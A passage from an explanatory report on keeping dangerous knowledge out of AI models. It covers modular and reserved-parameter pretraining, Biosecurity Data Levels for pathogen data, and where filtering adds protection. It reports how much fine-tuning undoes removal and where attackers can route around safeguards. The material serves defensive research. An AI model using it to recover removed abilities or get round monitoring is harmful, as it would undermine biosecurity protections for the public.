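5. After training, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero, or keeps them for trusted users.

The method tolerates labelling mistakes better than filtering does. Once the reserved parameters specialise in a subject, unlabelled text on that subject also changes mostly those parameters. Shilov and colleagues tested this by trying to remove Spanish from a small model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with 20% of the Spanish text (144 million tokens) left unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved parameters, the model predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model that had seen about 965,000 tokens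 of it. If a filter had missed the same text, the model would have trained on all 144 million tokens.

On Wikipedia, the method removed more biology knowledge than either filter and did less harm to knowledge of neighbouring subjects than the broad filter. Undoing it took 92 million tokens, the same as undoing the broad filter. It needed about 5% to 6% more training compute to reach the same general performance. However, the models were very small, and the researchers measured how well they predicted text, not what they could help someone do.

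Roland and colleagues extended the idea to several subjects at once. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* describes their 800-million-parameter model, which has separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for specialised code. The developer can turn each module on or off, so one training run gives 16 versions. The method matched filtering when every document had a label. When half the labels were missing, the model without its modules predicted the removed subjects as well as a normal model does 60% of the way through training, compared with 85% for the filtered model.

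The 60% also shows how much remains after removal, since most of what helps a model predict a virology paper is general English and science. The relative gap between filtered and unfiltered models grew with model size, but *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* notes that larger models are still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms. The fine-tuning test was also mild, at about half a million tokens, and Roland and colleagues expect a better-equipped attacker to recover part of the ability.

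The results also support O'Brien's plan for two versions. Training a filtered model further on one removed subject gave about the same performance as including that subject from the start. Shilov and colleagues cite other work suggesting that later training may be less effective, so whether this holds for large models remains open.

Anthropic has not used the modular method in any of its Claude models and isn't sure it ever will. The company also says that some dangerous abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any training method to separate.

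### Restricting the data

Vetting can also apply to the data. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes five Biosecurity Data Levels for pathogen data, based on how much each type might help an AI model acquire dangerous abilities. Level 0 covers the vast majority of biological data and carries no restrictions. At level 1, users would go through managed access, and the provider would keep logs and watch for unusual downloads. Level 2 adds identity checks, level 3 adds approval of the particular use, and level 4 adds screening in advance.

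For the top two levels, scientists would work in trusted research environments, where they bring their code to the data and take away only results that have passed a check. Health researchers in England and elsewhere already work this way with patient records, although not to train large AI models.

These controls would make retrieval and fine-tuning harder, so it would start to matter how hard the knowledge is to derive. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that adequate controls would therefore make it safer to release biological models openly. Maiwald and colleagues' results suggest that the controls would work, but only for the viral families they cover.

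The proposal covers only newly created data, so it does not restrict existing public collections. It also assumes that a model needs a particular kind of data to gain the related ability, but Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that some models can already predict from sequences alone how well viruses function. If models generalise well enough from unrestricted data, the levels would need revision.

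Scientists would face paperwork and delays. Committees at the US National Institutes of Health can take months to decide on requests for genetic data, so Bloomfield and colleagues want guaranteed deadlines, a right of appeal to a neutral body, and no restrictions on data about a pathogen that is causing a major outbreak. They also want other countries to adopt similar rules, because data published in one country is available in all the others.

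### Where raising the cost adds most

The table assumes that no comparable unfiltered model is available. "Scarce" information is material that a developer's crawler collected but an attacker would now struggle to find.

| | Public information | Scarce information |
|---|---|---|
| **Hosted model** | Adds little, because users can search for the text or paste it in. Classifiers and vetted access do most of the work. | Adds a moderate amount. Users have to derive the answer where the developer can see them, so a narrow filter and monitoring strengthen each other. |
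| **Open-weight model** | Adds some protection against novices who can't find or use the text, and little against anyone able to fine-tune. | Adds most. The attacker has nothing to paste in or fine-tune on, and the developer has no classifier to fall back on. |

A broad filter is easiest to justify when the model is open-weight and the information is scarce, particularly if scientists who need the missing subject can use a hosted version that includes it. When the information is public and the model is hosted, a broad filter mostly deprives legitimate users of knowledge and delays an attacker by a few minutes.
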